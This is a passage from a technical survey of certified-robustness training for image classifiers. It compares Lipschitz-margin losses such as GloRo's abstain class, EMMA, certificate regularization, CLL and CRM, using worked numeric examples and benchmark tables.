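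Let $F^k(x)$ be the set of the $k$ highest-scoring classes. The smallest lead of any class in the set over any class outside it, after allowing for perturbations, is

$$m^k(x)=\min_{j\in F^k(x),\ i\notin F^k(x)}\big(f_j(x)-f_i(x)-\varepsilon K_{ji}\big).$$

If $m^k(x)$ is positive, no outsider can enter the set. The network takes the best value over all permitted $k$ and subtracts it from the top score:

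$$f_\bot(x)=\max_i f_i(x)-\max_{k\le K}m^k(x).$$

With $K=1$ this reduces to the original formula. For example, suppose the scores are 3.0 for "highway", 2.8 for "annual crop" and 0.5 for "forest", with all constants equal to 1 and a budget of 0.5. The original formula gives $f_\bot=3.3$, which exceeds the top score, so the network outputs $\bot$. For $k=2$, the smallest lead is $2.8-0.5-0.5=1.8$, so the relaxed score of $\bot$ is 1.2. This guarantees that the answer will remain "highway" or "annual crop".

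A second version, affinity robustness, lets the user specify groups of classes that may appear together. It uses only values of $k$ for which the top-$k$ set lies inside one of these groups. The formula for $\bot$ is otherwise unchanged.

Margin losses are harder to extend to these guarantees. In their supplement, Leino and Fredrikson note that a hinge loss needs a specific gap to enforce, while the relaxed condition can hold for any one of several values of $k$, and it isn't clear which one the loss should enforce. The maximum over $k$ in the formula for $\bot$ selects a value separately for each input, and cross-entropy needs no change. They also see no obvious way to design such a loss for IBP.

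Leino and Fredrikson compared the guarantees at a budget of 0.141. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten land-use classes, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, which its designers grouped into 20 superclasses. An image counts as certified if the true label is in the guaranteed set.

| Dataset | Guarantee | Certified | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Single label | 74.9% | 20.4% |
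| EuroSAT | May add "highway" and "river" | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | May also add the two crop classes | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| EuroSAT | Up to 3 labels | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single label | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels from one superclass | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Up to 5 labels | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Single label | 22.4% | 63.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Up to 5 labels | 27.7% | 44.7% |

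Certified accuracy necessarily rises when several answers count as correct, so the rows for one dataset measure different things. The refusals are more informative. The single-label network refused 39% of the highway images in EuroSAT, and the network that could return up to three labels certified 72% of those images, often with a pair such as "highway" and "residential buildings". On CIFAR-100, 78% of the guaranteed sets fell within a single superclass, although training did not use the superclasses.

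Leino and Fredrikson also suggest that the relaxed objective makes training more effective. On CIFAR-100, the five-label network gave a single-label guarantee for 5% of the images for which the single-label network gave no guarantee. That is weak evidence, because the five-label network may have lost single-label guarantees on other images.

The last experiment uses ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises one of five manoeuvres, from hard left to hard right. The permitted groups are pairs of neighbouring manoeuvres, so a perturbation may change "left" to "hard left" but not to "right". The original data are not public, so Leino and Fredrikson labelled random inputs with a published network. Their classifier was both correct and certified on 74.9% of inputs at a budget of 0.01, and it rejected 19.5%. An earlier method by Gopinath and colleagues, which searches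 for the largest safe radius around each point, took 7.6 hours on average for the points it could certify and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of them. The network with $\bot$ certifies a whole batch in milliseconds, but the two methods' success rates aren't directly comparable because they measure different quantities.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson maintain a code library, *gloro*, that implements both the original class and the relaxed versions.

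## 2021 to 2023: the two objectives on the same scores, and a loss that combines them

Once training is over, nothing in a network's structure shows whether it learned from a margin offset or from an extra class. Either way it is an ordinary classifier with a known Lipschitz bound, and it certifies an input if the predicted class $j$ leads every rival $i$ by enough:

$$f_j(x)-f_i(x)\ge\varepsilon K_{ji}.$$

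Lipschitz-margin training (LMT) divides the gap by the Lipschitz constant and compares the result with $\varepsilon$, while a GloRo network compares the top score with that of $\bot$. Both tests use the same inequality, arranged differently. The 2018 version of LMT used the cruder constant $\sqrt2L$ for every pair of classes, but anyone can compute $K_{ji}$ from the weights of a trained LMT network, or append $\bot$ to it, without retraining.

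Brau and colleagues express both methods using the same quantity, $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, and Losch and colleagues classify both as Lipschitz margin losses. If two networks share an architecture and training settings, any difference in certified accuracy has to come from the loss.

### What each loss adds to the denominator

Take an input that the network classifies correctly, and suppose for simplicity that $K_{ji}$ has the same value $K$ for every pair of classes. Write $a_i=e^{f_i(x)-f_y(x)}$ for the weight of rival $i$ relative to the true class $y$, and $E=e^{\varepsilon K}$. Then the losses are

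$$\ell_{\text{plain}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}a_i\Big),\qquad \ell_{\text{offset}}=\log\Big(1+E\sum_{i\neq y}a_i\Big),$$

$$\ell_{\text{extra}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}a_i+E\max_{i\neq y}a_i\Big).$$

The offset loss multiplies the weight of every rival by $E$. The extra-class loss leaves those weights unchanged and adds the nearest rival's weight a second time, multiplied by $E$.

With two classes there is one rival, and its total weight under the extra-class loss is $(1+E)a$. The extra-class loss is then the offset loss with an offset of $\log(1+e^{\varepsilon K})$ instead of $\varepsilon K$. If the certificate requires a gap of 0.71, the equivalent offset is 1.11. If it requires 2.2, as in the CIFAR-10 network of 2021, the equivalent offset is 2.31, so the two losses are nearly the same. They differ most when the required gap is small. At a budget of zero, the offset loss becomes plain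 cross-entropy, while the extra-class loss still counts the nearest rival twice.

With more classes, either loss can be larger. The extra-class loss is larger exactly when the nearest rival has more than a share $1-e^{-\varepsilon K}$ of the rivals' total weight. This threshold is about half for a required gap $\varepsilon K$ of 0.71, and 89% for a gap of 2.2. The offset loss is therefore usually larger when many classes compete at once.

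The number of rivals also affects the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the Lipschitz constant $K$. This gradient is $\varepsilon$ times the combined probability of all rivals under the offset loss, but only $\varepsilon$ times the probability of $\bot$ under the extra-class loss. In an extreme case, there are 200 classes, all 199 rivals are tied, the true class has a probability of one half, and the required gap is 0.71. The class $\bot$ then holds about 1% of the probability that isn't on the true class, so the extra-class loss's gradient is about a hundredth of the offset loss's. The difference is smaller for real images, which have a few close rivals and many distant ones.

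### Three inputs

For example, suppose a network has three classes and class 1 is the true class in every case. Let $K=\sqrt2$, the value the general bound gives when the score vector has Lipschitz constant 1, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. A certificate then requires a gap of $0.5\sqrt2\approx0.707$.

| Scores | Plain cross-entropy | Offset loss | Extra-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.170 | 0.319 | 0.378 |
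| (1.5, 1, 0) | 0.604 | 0.987 | 1.118 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.408 | 1.982 | 1.811 |

The network certifies the first input because its radius, $2/\sqrt2\approx1.41$, is well above the threshold. It classifies the second correctly but with a radius of only 0.35, so it outputs $\bot$. It misclassifies the third as class 2, which leads by 1. That lead is more than 0.707, so the network issues a valid certificate for the wrong label.

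On the first two inputs the extra-class loss is larger than the offset loss, because the nearest rival holds 73% of the rivals' weight. But its gradient with respect to the Lipschitz constant $K$ is smaller, at 0.09 against 0.14 on the first input and 0.20 against 0.31 on the second. A larger share of the extra-class loss's gradient falls on the scores, and mostly on one of them. On the first input it pushes the score of class 2 down with a gradient of 0.28 and that of class 3 with 0.03, while the offset loss gives 0.20 and 0.07.

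### When the network is wrong

The third input exposes a difference that has nothing to do with the number of rivals. GloRo builds $\bot$ from the rivals of the *predicted* class, and the network predicts class 2. The true class is now one of the rivals, and in fact the nearest one, so

$$f_\bot=f_1+\varepsilon K=1.707.$$

Anything that raises the true class's score raises $\bot$ by the same amount. In the loss, the term for $\bot$ becomes $e^{f_\bot-f_1}=E$, a constant as long as $K$ is fixed:

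$$\ell_{\text{extra}}=\log\Big(1+E+\sum_{i\neq 1}a_i\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial\ell_{\text{extra}}}{\partial f_1}=-\frac{\sum_{i\neq1}a_i}{1+E+\sum_{i\neq1}a_i}.$$

The two rivals have weights $e^{1}$ and $e^{-1}$, which add up to 3.09, and $E$ is 2.03. The gradient on the true score is therefore $-3.09/6.11\approx-0.50$. The offset loss gives −0.86 and plain cross-entropy gives −0.76, so on this input adding $\bot$ makes the correction weaker than it would be with no robustness term. Adding $\bot$ also pushes $K$ down, which helps little here because a smaller $K$ mainly enlarges the certified radius of the wrong label.

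The effect is largest for near misses. If class 2 led by 10 instead of 1, its weight would be much larger than $E$ and all the gradients would be close to −1. The gradient of the extra-class loss jumps at the decision boundary. With two classes and the same constants, its size with respect to the margin is 0.25 just before the true class takes the lead and 0.75 just after. For a required gap of 2.2, the values are 0.09 and 0.91. The loss therefore pushes much harder on an image that the network barely gets right than on one it barely gets wrong.

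All this follows from the published formula, and the documentation for Leino and colleagues' code library is consistent with it. The documentation describes $\bot$ as an output of the network, which receives only the image, so $\bot$ cannot depend on the true class. The label enters later, when the loss function appends a zero for $\bot$. If $\bot$ were instead built around the true class during training, the third input would have a loss of 2.26 and a gradient of −0.90. The documentation doesn't show the calculation itself, so the code could still treat misclassified training images specially.

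The variant modelled on TRADES, which Leino and colleagues used for their main networks, makes the problem worse. Its loss is the plain loss plus $\lambda$ times a penalty for coming close to $\bot$. The penalty ignores the label, and they motivate the loss by assuming that the predicted class is correct. That assumption fails on the third input, where the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to become more confident in the wrong class. Each unit of $\lambda$ adds about 0.25 to the gradient on the true score.

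| $\lambda$ | Gradient on the true score |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain cross-entropy) | −0.76 |
| 1 (ordinary extra-class loss) | −0.50 |
| 1.2 | −0.45 |
| 3 | about 0 |
| 10 | +1.75 |

A positive gradient means that training lowers the true score. At $\lambda=10$, the value reached in the Tiny ImageNet run, a training step would make this mistake worse. This matters more if many training images are still narrowly misclassified when $\lambda$ gets large. The library's documentation recommends starting with a small $\lambda$ and raising it, so that the network learns to be accurate as well as robust. The gradients above suggest one reason that order would help.

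### The shifting rival

Hu and colleagues, three of whom wrote the original GloRo paper, criticized the extra class for a different reason. Because $\bot$ is a maximum, each training step adds robustness pressure against only one rival class, while the others still appear in the loss but without an offset. If two rivals are almost equally close, the step pushes one back and barely moves the other, which may be the nearest at the next step, a pattern they compare to whack-a-mole.

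The preference is sharp. With scores of 3, 1.0 and 0.9 for classes 1, 2 and 3, and the constants used above, the extra-class loss pushes class 2 down with a gradient of 0.27 and class 3 with a gradient of 0.08. The first gradient is more than three times the second, although the scores differ by only 0.1. Under the offset loss, the gradients are 0.18 and 0.16.

To measure how often the rival changes, Hu and colleagues trained a network with the TRADES variant on three datasets and recorded the second-highest class for every training image in every epoch. During the first 100 epochs, that class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of Tiny ImageNet images, but for only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so the results are consistent with the problem growing with the number of classes.

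The figures show that on Tiny ImageNet the target of the robustness term is probably unstable early in training. They don't establish that the loss is responsible, because near-ties for second place are more common with 200 classes under any loss, and the comparison has no run with plain cross-entropy or an offset. The runner-up is also only a proxy for the class that determines $\bot$. When the constants $K_{ji}$ differ, a class further down can determine it, as "truck" did for the cat photograph at larger budgets. And a change of rival matters little if the network had already pushed both rivals far enough away.

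### EMMA

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose is a loss called Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA). It goes back to putting offsets on all the rivals at once, but the size of each offset depends on how far the network has already got against that rival. Let

$$\kappa_i(x)=\frac{f_y(x)-f_i(x)}{K_{yi}}$$

be the radius that the network can currently certify against rival $i$. It is negative if that rival is ahead of the true class. The loss is

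$$\ell_{\text{EMMA}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{f_i(x)-f_y(x)+\tilde\varepsilon_iK_{yi}}\Big),\qquad \tilde\varepsilon_i=\min\big(\varepsilon,\max(0,\kappa_i(x))\big).$$

So each rival falls into one of three ranges:

- A rival that is ahead of the true class gets no offset, and the network first has to learn the right order.
- If the true class leads by less than the certificate requires, the offset equals the current gap and the rival exactly ties with the true class.
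- A rival that is already far enough behind gets the full offset, $\varepsilon K_{yi}$.

Hu and colleagues train without the extra class, then add it back to certify, using the same formula as in 2021.

Much of this was already in LMT, whose softening factor also shrinks the offset on inputs that miss their target. But LMT uses a single factor for all rivals, set by the closest one. EMMA sets the size separately for each rival and replaces $\sqrt2L$ with the sharper constant for each pair. On the three inputs from before, the losses are:

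| Scores | Full offset | LMT with its single factor | EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.319 |
| (1.5, 1, 0) | 0.987 | 0.862 | 0.897 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1.982 | 1.408 | 1.496 |

On the first input, both rival classes are beyond the required radius, so all three losses agree. On the second, EMMA gives class 2 an offset of 0.5, which brings it level with the true class, and gives class 3 the full 0.707. LMT's single factor gives both classes 0.5. On the third, where class 2 scores above the true class, LMT reduces to plain cross-entropy, while EMMA drops the offset only for class 2 and still requires the full gap over class 3. EMMA's gradient on the true score is −0.78, slightly larger in magnitude than plain cross-entropy's and much larger than the extra-class loss's −0.50.

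Brau and colleagues describe EMMA differently. They say the offset depends on the runner-up, so training requires a large radius against the closest class rather than uniformly against all classes. In the definition by Hu and colleagues, each rival class has its own offset, and close rivals get less than the full amount. For the second input, the offset is 0.5 for the nearer class and 0.707 for the farther one.

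### Why the offset has to be a constant

In the middle range the offset equals the gap, so the exponent in the loss is zero whatever the scores are. Hu and colleagues point out that if gradients flowed through $\tilde\varepsilon_i$, the term would be a constant and rival $i$ would drop out of training. They therefore treat $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ as a fixed number when computing gradients.

One can work out what the resulting update does. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the altered scores give to rival $i$. With the offset frozen at $\tilde\varepsilon_i=\kappa_i$, that rival's contribution to the gradient with respect to the weights is

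$$q_i\big(\nabla f_i-\nabla f_y+\kappa_i\nabla K_{yi}\big)=-q_i\,K_{yi}\,\nabla\kappa_i.$$

The equality follows from applying the quotient rule to $\kappa_i$. For every rival in the middle range, a step of gradient descent therefore directly increases the certified radius against that rival. Multiplying the last layer by ten changes neither the radius nor the loss terms for these rivals, so those terms favor neither larger nor smaller scores. Once an input has met its target, inflating the scores lowers the loss again, as it does with a full offset.

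As a side effect, the loss value becomes a poor measure of progress. With two classes, it stays at $\log2\approx0.69$ while the gap grows from zero to the required size, even though the network is becoming more robust.

The next table compares the losses in the two-class case, with a required gap of 0.707 and $K$ fixed. As before, "pull" is the size of the gradient with respect to the margin.

| Margin of the true class | Pull, full offset | Pull, extra class | Pull, EMMA |
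|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| −0.1 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

EMMA has no jump at the decision boundary. Its pull falls to one half as a wrong answer approaches the boundary, stays there until the input meets its target, and then fades along the same curve as with a full offset. The pull is never stronger than with a full offset, and it is noticeably weaker on inputs that are hard to certify. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' argument that a fixed offset restricts the network too much.

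In practice, the training target is larger than the test budget. Over the first half of training, Hu and colleagues raise $\varepsilon$ in the loss from a tenth of the test budget to twice that budget, then keep it there. With a test budget of 36/255, an image therefore stays in the middle range until its radius reaches 72/255. The larger target leaves some room for robustness to be lower on new images than on training images.

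### EMMA against the extra class

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with the TRADES variant of the extra-class loss on their own LiResNet, a residual network designed to keep its Lipschitz bound tight, and on a version with an ordinary convolution in place of each residual block. Each entry gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at 36/255, in per cent.

| Dataset | Architecture | TRADES variant | EMMA |
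|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | LiResNet | 79.6 / 66.2 | 80.4 / 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 71.7 / 58.8 | 72.5 / 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | LiResNet | 57.8 / 37.3 | 54.2 / 37.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ConvNet | 53.4 / 34.0 | 50.6 / 35.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | LiResNet | 45.8 / 28.8 | 43.6 / 30.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ConvNet | 42.2 / 26.6 | 40.0 / 27.4 |

EMMA has the higher certified accuracy in all six comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the gains are 0.1 and 0.4 points, the smaller of which is ten of the 10,000 test images. On the datasets with more classes, the gains range from 0.5 to 1.5 points. For the LiResNet on Tiny ImageNet, the appendix gives 30.0% instead of 30.3%, which would reduce the largest gain to 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues take the larger gains with more classes as support for their account of the shifting rival. The gain does grow with the number of classes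 for the LiResNet, but for the ConvNet it is slightly larger with 100 classes than with 200, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs.

The clean accuracies appear only in the appendix. EMMA raises them by 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 but lowers them by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the other two datasets. With the LiResNet on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy falls by 3.6 points while certified accuracy rises by half a point. The share of the network's correct answers that it can certify rises from 65% to 70%, mostly because it has fewer correct answers.

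In the 2021 GloRo runs, a larger $\lambda$ similarly raised one accuracy and lowered the other, so a different $\lambda$ might have produced some of EMMA's gain on the larger datasets. The table has only one setting per loss, so it doesn't show whether EMMA is a better loss or just balances the two accuracies differently. On CIFAR-10 both accuracies went up, so this objection doesn't apply, but the gains are tiny.

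The experiment also doesn't show that an extra class trains worse than an offset. EMMA differs from the TRADES variant in at least three ways: it puts offsets on all the rivals, it shrinks those offsets on inputs that are hard to certify, and it measures every gap from the true class instead of the predicted one. Only the first addresses the shifting rival. The third removes the weak correction on misclassified images, and that would help even if the rival never changed. Separating the effects of these changes would require at least a run with a full offset and a run with LMT's single factor, on the same network and with the same budget schedule. The comparison includes neither run, and it also omits the plain extra-class loss.

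Hu and colleagues tried a full offset, with the constant $K_{yi}$ for each pair, and describe the outcome in their appendix without figures. To keep the network from underfitting, they had to use weaker data augmentation or a smaller training budget. The network then tended to overfit, with a wider gap between clean and certified accuracy, and did worse overall than with EMMA. If this holds up, putting offsets on all the rivals isn't enough, and the gradual adjustment accounts for a good part of EMMA's advantage. The original offset loss, without its softening factor, would also be no better than the extra class on networks of this kind, although Hu and colleagues don't say there how the full offset compared with the TRADES variant.

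EMMA does not remove the difficulty with many classes. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets with EMMA on random subsets of ImageNet, from 100 classes up to the full 1,000, at a much larger budget of 1. From the smallest subset to the full set, an ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell by about 10%, while the certified network's clean and certified accuracy both fell by about 30%. They suggest that the cause is geometric, since a certified classifier needs a gap of $2\varepsilon$ between every two regions with different labels, and keeping all of those gaps clear of real images gets harder with more classes. They also note that ImageNet contains mislabelled images and photographs with several objects, for which guaranteeing a single label may be inappropriate.

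## 2020 to 2025: losses that choose how much margin each input gets

If two images with different labels both have valid certificates, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them, since no point can have two labels. So a wider margin for one image can mean a narrower margin for another. EMMA accounts for this by clipping its offsets on images that are still hard to certify. Several other losses from the same years divide the available margin differently.

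A made-up data set shows what is at stake. Six points lie on a line: two of class A at position 0, one of class B at 1, one of class A at 2, and two of class B at 3. The gap between the two scores may change by at most 1 per unit of distance, so the certified radius of a correctly classified point equals its margin. Compare two classifiers:

- The zigzag classifier has A ahead by 0.5 at positions 0 and 2, and B ahead by 0.5 at 1 and 3. All six points are right, each with a radius of 0.5.
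- The sloping classifier lets A's lead fall steadily from 1.5 at position 0 to −1.5 at position 3. The four outer points are right with a radius of 1.5, and the two inner points are wrong by 0.5.

At a budget of 0.4, the zigzag certifies all six points, while the slope certifies four and misclassifies the other two. But if errors count as zero, the slope's average radius is 1.0, twice the zigzag's. The slope also has a slightly lower ordinary cross-entropy, at 0.459 against 0.474.

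### Subtracting the radius from the loss

In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2022) added a term that pays directly for certified radius. Their reason, according to Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, was that cross-entropy alone does not widen the margins of Lipschitz networks. With $m(x)$ the margin of the true class, certificate regularization uses

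$$\ell_{\text{CR}}=\ell_{\text{plain}}-\gamma\,\max\big(0,\,m(x)\big).$$

When the Lipschitz constant is fixed, the margin is proportional to the radius, so the second term is a multiple of the certified radius.

The pull of cross-entropy weakens as the margin grows, but the new term keeps the pull on every correctly classified input at $\gamma$ or more, however wide its margin. On the six points, with $\gamma=0.5$, the loss is 0.224 for the zigzag and −0.041 for the slope, so it favors the slope much more strongly than before.

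If one class is common enough, the regularizer can outweigh cross-entropy. Adding a constant $c$ to one class's score doesn't change the Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are two classes, and a share $s$ of the inputs belongs to the first. Raising that class's score by a large $c$ lowers the regularizer by about $\gamma sc$ and raises cross-entropy by about $(1-s)c$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the total loss falls without limit once $s$ exceeds two thirds, and the network ends up giving every input the same label. This doesn't happen on balanced data sets such as CIFAR-10 at the usual values of $\gamma$.

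In practice the weight $\gamma$ seems to matter little. Losch and colleagues trained a ten-layer network of Singla and colleagues' type on Tiny ImageNet with $\gamma$ between 0.05 and 0.4. Certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 21.1% and 21.5%, and clean accuracy between 32.0% and 32.2%. They also tested three network depths and $\gamma$ values of 0, 0.3 and 1 on "two moons", a toy problem in which the classes form interlocking crescents. No combination certified more than 90% of the points, although a perfect solution exists at the perturbation budget they used.

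Lai and colleagues raise three objections to the regularizer. Its gradient jumps where an input becomes correctly classified, it tends to trade clean accuracy for margin, and its gradient goes to infinity as the probability of the true class approaches one, so confident inputs outweigh the rest of the batch. The last objection is overstated. The gradient goes to infinity only with respect to the probability, and near one, even a large change in the scores barely moves the probability. With respect to the scores the network computes, the gradient is $\gamma$. Easy inputs can still dominate a batch, but only because there are many of them and their gradients don't shrink as the network grows more confident.

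### Offset and temperature

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-orthogonal layers for efficient general-purpose Lipschitz networks*, went back to an offset and added a temperature. For networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, their loss is

$$\ell_{\text{OT}}=T\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{(f_i(x)-f_y(x)+\xi)/T}\Big),$$

where $\xi$ is the offset and $T$ the temperature. Both stay fixed during training. With two classes, an input of margin $m$ gets a pull of

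$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(m-\xi)/T}}.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the loss becomes the hinge loss with a target of $\xi$. As $T$ grows, the pull approaches one half for every input, so training maximises the average margin. The temperature therefore determines how sharply the loss distinguishes inputs with enough margin from those without.

On the six points with no offset, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 reverses the ranking and gives the zigzag a loss of 0.032 and the slope 0.178. With an offset of $\xi=2$ and $T=0.75$, the slope again has the lower loss, at 1.383 against 1.595 for the zigzag. No classifier can give the inner points a margin of 2, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to widen the margins of the outer points.

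In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) argue that the Lipschitz constraint need not reduce accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce any decision boundary, because the distance to the boundary, the score in Leino's theorem, has slope at most 1. In their view, the loss and its temperature or margin mostly determine how a trained network balances accuracy and robustness. They also prove that maximising the average margin can produce a classifier that is wrong almost half the time, even when the two classes do not overlap.

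The argument about boundaries concerns all 1-Lipschitz functions, and a network of limited size may not be able to represent the one required. But there is good evidence that the loss has a large effect in real networks too. Losch and colleagues trained the same eight-convolution network on Tiny ImageNet twice with the loss described next, using the same bounding method and changing only the loss's two main settings. One version had a clean accuracy of 39.8% and certified 25.9% of test images at 36/255 and 10.7% at 108/255. The other version's figures were 33.5%, 25.3% and 13.8%.

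### A temperature measured in input distance

A fixed temperature has no effect on a network that can rescale its own scores. If $T$ doubles, the network can double its last layer's weights and biases, and the loss stays the same. Losch and colleagues confirmed this by adding a temperature to GloRo, which hardly changed the accuracies.

Prach and Lampert avoid the problem by fixing the Lipschitz constant. The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) of Losch and colleagues instead divides each gap by the current constant. Let $r_i(x)=(f_y(x)-f_i(x))/K_{yi}$ be the certified radius against rival $i$, as in EMMA. Their multi-class definition then simplifies to

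$$\ell_{\text{CLL}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{(2\varepsilon-r_i(x))/\sigma}\Big)+\lambda K^2,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\varepsilon}{\log\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

The first part is cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature, applied to radii instead of scores, so the scale $\sigma$ is a temperature measured in input distance. Losch and colleagues derive $\sigma$ by requiring a logistic curve to rise from probability $p$ at distance $\varepsilon$ on the wrong side of the boundary to $1-p$ at the same distance on the right side. They call $p$ the slack, because a larger $p$ flattens the curve and lowers the penalty for inputs that miss their target.

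The first part of the loss depends only on the ratio of the gap to the constant $K$, so it doesn't change if both grow by the same factor. The small penalty $\lambda K^2$ keeps $K$ from growing without limit. On CIFAR-10, values of $\lambda$ from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-4}$ worked about equally well.

The published formula for $\sigma$ needs a correction, because it breaks down when $p$ is one half or more and some of the experiments use values up to 0.8. The Lipschitz constants that Losch and colleagues report fit the formula if $p/2$ replaces $p$. For the first Tiny ImageNet network, with $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $p=0.01$, this gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.094. The loss gradient then falls to half its maximum at a radius of $2\varepsilon=1$, about seven times the budget of 36/255, and is still above 99% of its maximum for an image with a radius of 0.5. With $p$ this small, CLL behaves almost like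 a hinge loss whose target radius is far above the budget.

Losch and colleagues instead argue that CLL succeeds because it allows larger Lipschitz constants, while other losses make the constant too small and the decision boundary too smooth to fit the data. On two moons, GloRo's boundary does become smoother as the target grows, and GloRo fails to certify some points that CLL certifies. But the constant in this argument is that of the network and the loss combined, which for CLL is $1/\sigma$, a value chosen before training. The network's own constant rose to 709 in one CIFAR-10 run, which has no effect on the certificates because the gaps grew along with it. A simpler reading is that CLL makes the temperature adjustable in networks where it previously had no effect.

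The slack moves a network along the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.8 in a small network lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy at 36/255 peaked at 61.9% with $p=0.4$. Increasing the offset from its standard value to 0.2, with the scale unchanged, similarly raised certified accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

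For their main comparison, Losch and colleagues replaced the loss in existing networks and chose $\varepsilon$ and $p$ so that clean accuracy roughly matched or exceeded that of the original network. CPL and SLL are two designs of 1-Lipschitz layer, each used in an 85-layer network. The entries give clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 and 108/255, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Loss replaced | Original | CLL |
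|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | GloRo | 77.4 / 59.6 / 24.8 | 77.6 / 61.4 / 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, CPL | Margin loss with fixed scale | 78.5 / 64.4 / 33.0 | 78.8 / 65.9 / 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | Offset with temperature | 73.3 / 65.8 / 51.3 | 73.0 / 65.5 / 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100, CPL | Margin loss with fixed scale | 47.8 / 33.4 / 12.6 | 47.9 / 36.3 / 21.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, small | GloRo | 39.5 / 23.9 / 9.0 | 39.8 / 25.9 / 10.7 |

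The gains are largest at the larger budget, reaching 8.9 points for CPL on CIFAR-100. On the SLL network, which already used Prach and Lampert's loss, CLL doesn't improve certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and adds only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. This is expected if the benefit comes from the offset and temperature, because the two losses are nearly the same when the constant is fixed. The CLL figures are averages over nine runs, so the bigger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Tuning may account for part of them, because Losch and colleagues chose two settings to suit each network and took most of the baselines as published.

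### Maximising a lower bound on the radius

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, also start from the radius but keep it separate from cross-entropy. Their method, certified radius maximization (CRM), minimises

$$\ell_{\text{CRM}}=\ell_{\text{plain}}+\lambda\,g\big(r_t(x)\big)\ \text{ on correct inputs},\qquad r_t(x)=-\frac1t\log\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-t\,r_i(x)},$$

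and plain cross-entropy on the others. The function $g$ decreases as the radius grows, and $r_t$ is a smooth stand-in for the smallest of the radii $r_i$. It never exceeds the true certified radius and falls short of it by at most $\log(C-1)/t$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

In the earlier cat photograph, the radii were 1.0 against "dog" and 0.9 against "truck". With $t=10$, the smooth minimum is 0.87, and about 73% of the gradient comes from the "truck" radius and 27% from the "dog" radius. With a hard minimum, all of the gradient would come from "truck" until "dog" became the nearest rival. The smooth minimum therefore reduces the whack-a-mole pattern that Hu and colleagues describe in the extra-class loss.

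The shape of $g$ determines which inputs get the margin. Earlier work on adversarial training recommended a curve that is steep near the decision boundary and flatter further away, so that vulnerable inputs count for more. Fazlyab and colleagues found no significant benefit from the curvature and used a linear function. Wherever $g$ is a straight line, all correct inputs get the same push per unit of radius, as with the certificate regularizer. CRM adds a separate constant for each pair of classes and a gradient that lowers those constants where they limit the radius.

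Their other contribution is a tighter bound on the constants, called LipLT. A ReLU can be split into a straight line and a remainder, $\text{ReLU}(z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z|$. For two linear layers $W_0$ and $W_1$ with a ReLU in between, the straight-line parts combine into a single matrix, which gives

$$K\le\tfrac12\|W_1W_0\|+\tfrac12\|W_1\|\,\|W_0\|.$$

This bound is never larger than the product bound. For the earlier pair of layers that cancel each other out, the product bound is 4 and the new bound is 2.5. For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues apply the same step recursively. On their MNIST network, the average constant for a pair of classes was 266 with the product bound and 64 with LipLT. At a budget of 1.58, the product bound certified barely 1% of the test images, while LipLT certified 63.4%. The difference is partly due to training, because the weights adapted to the bound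 in the loss and nothing kept the product bound small.

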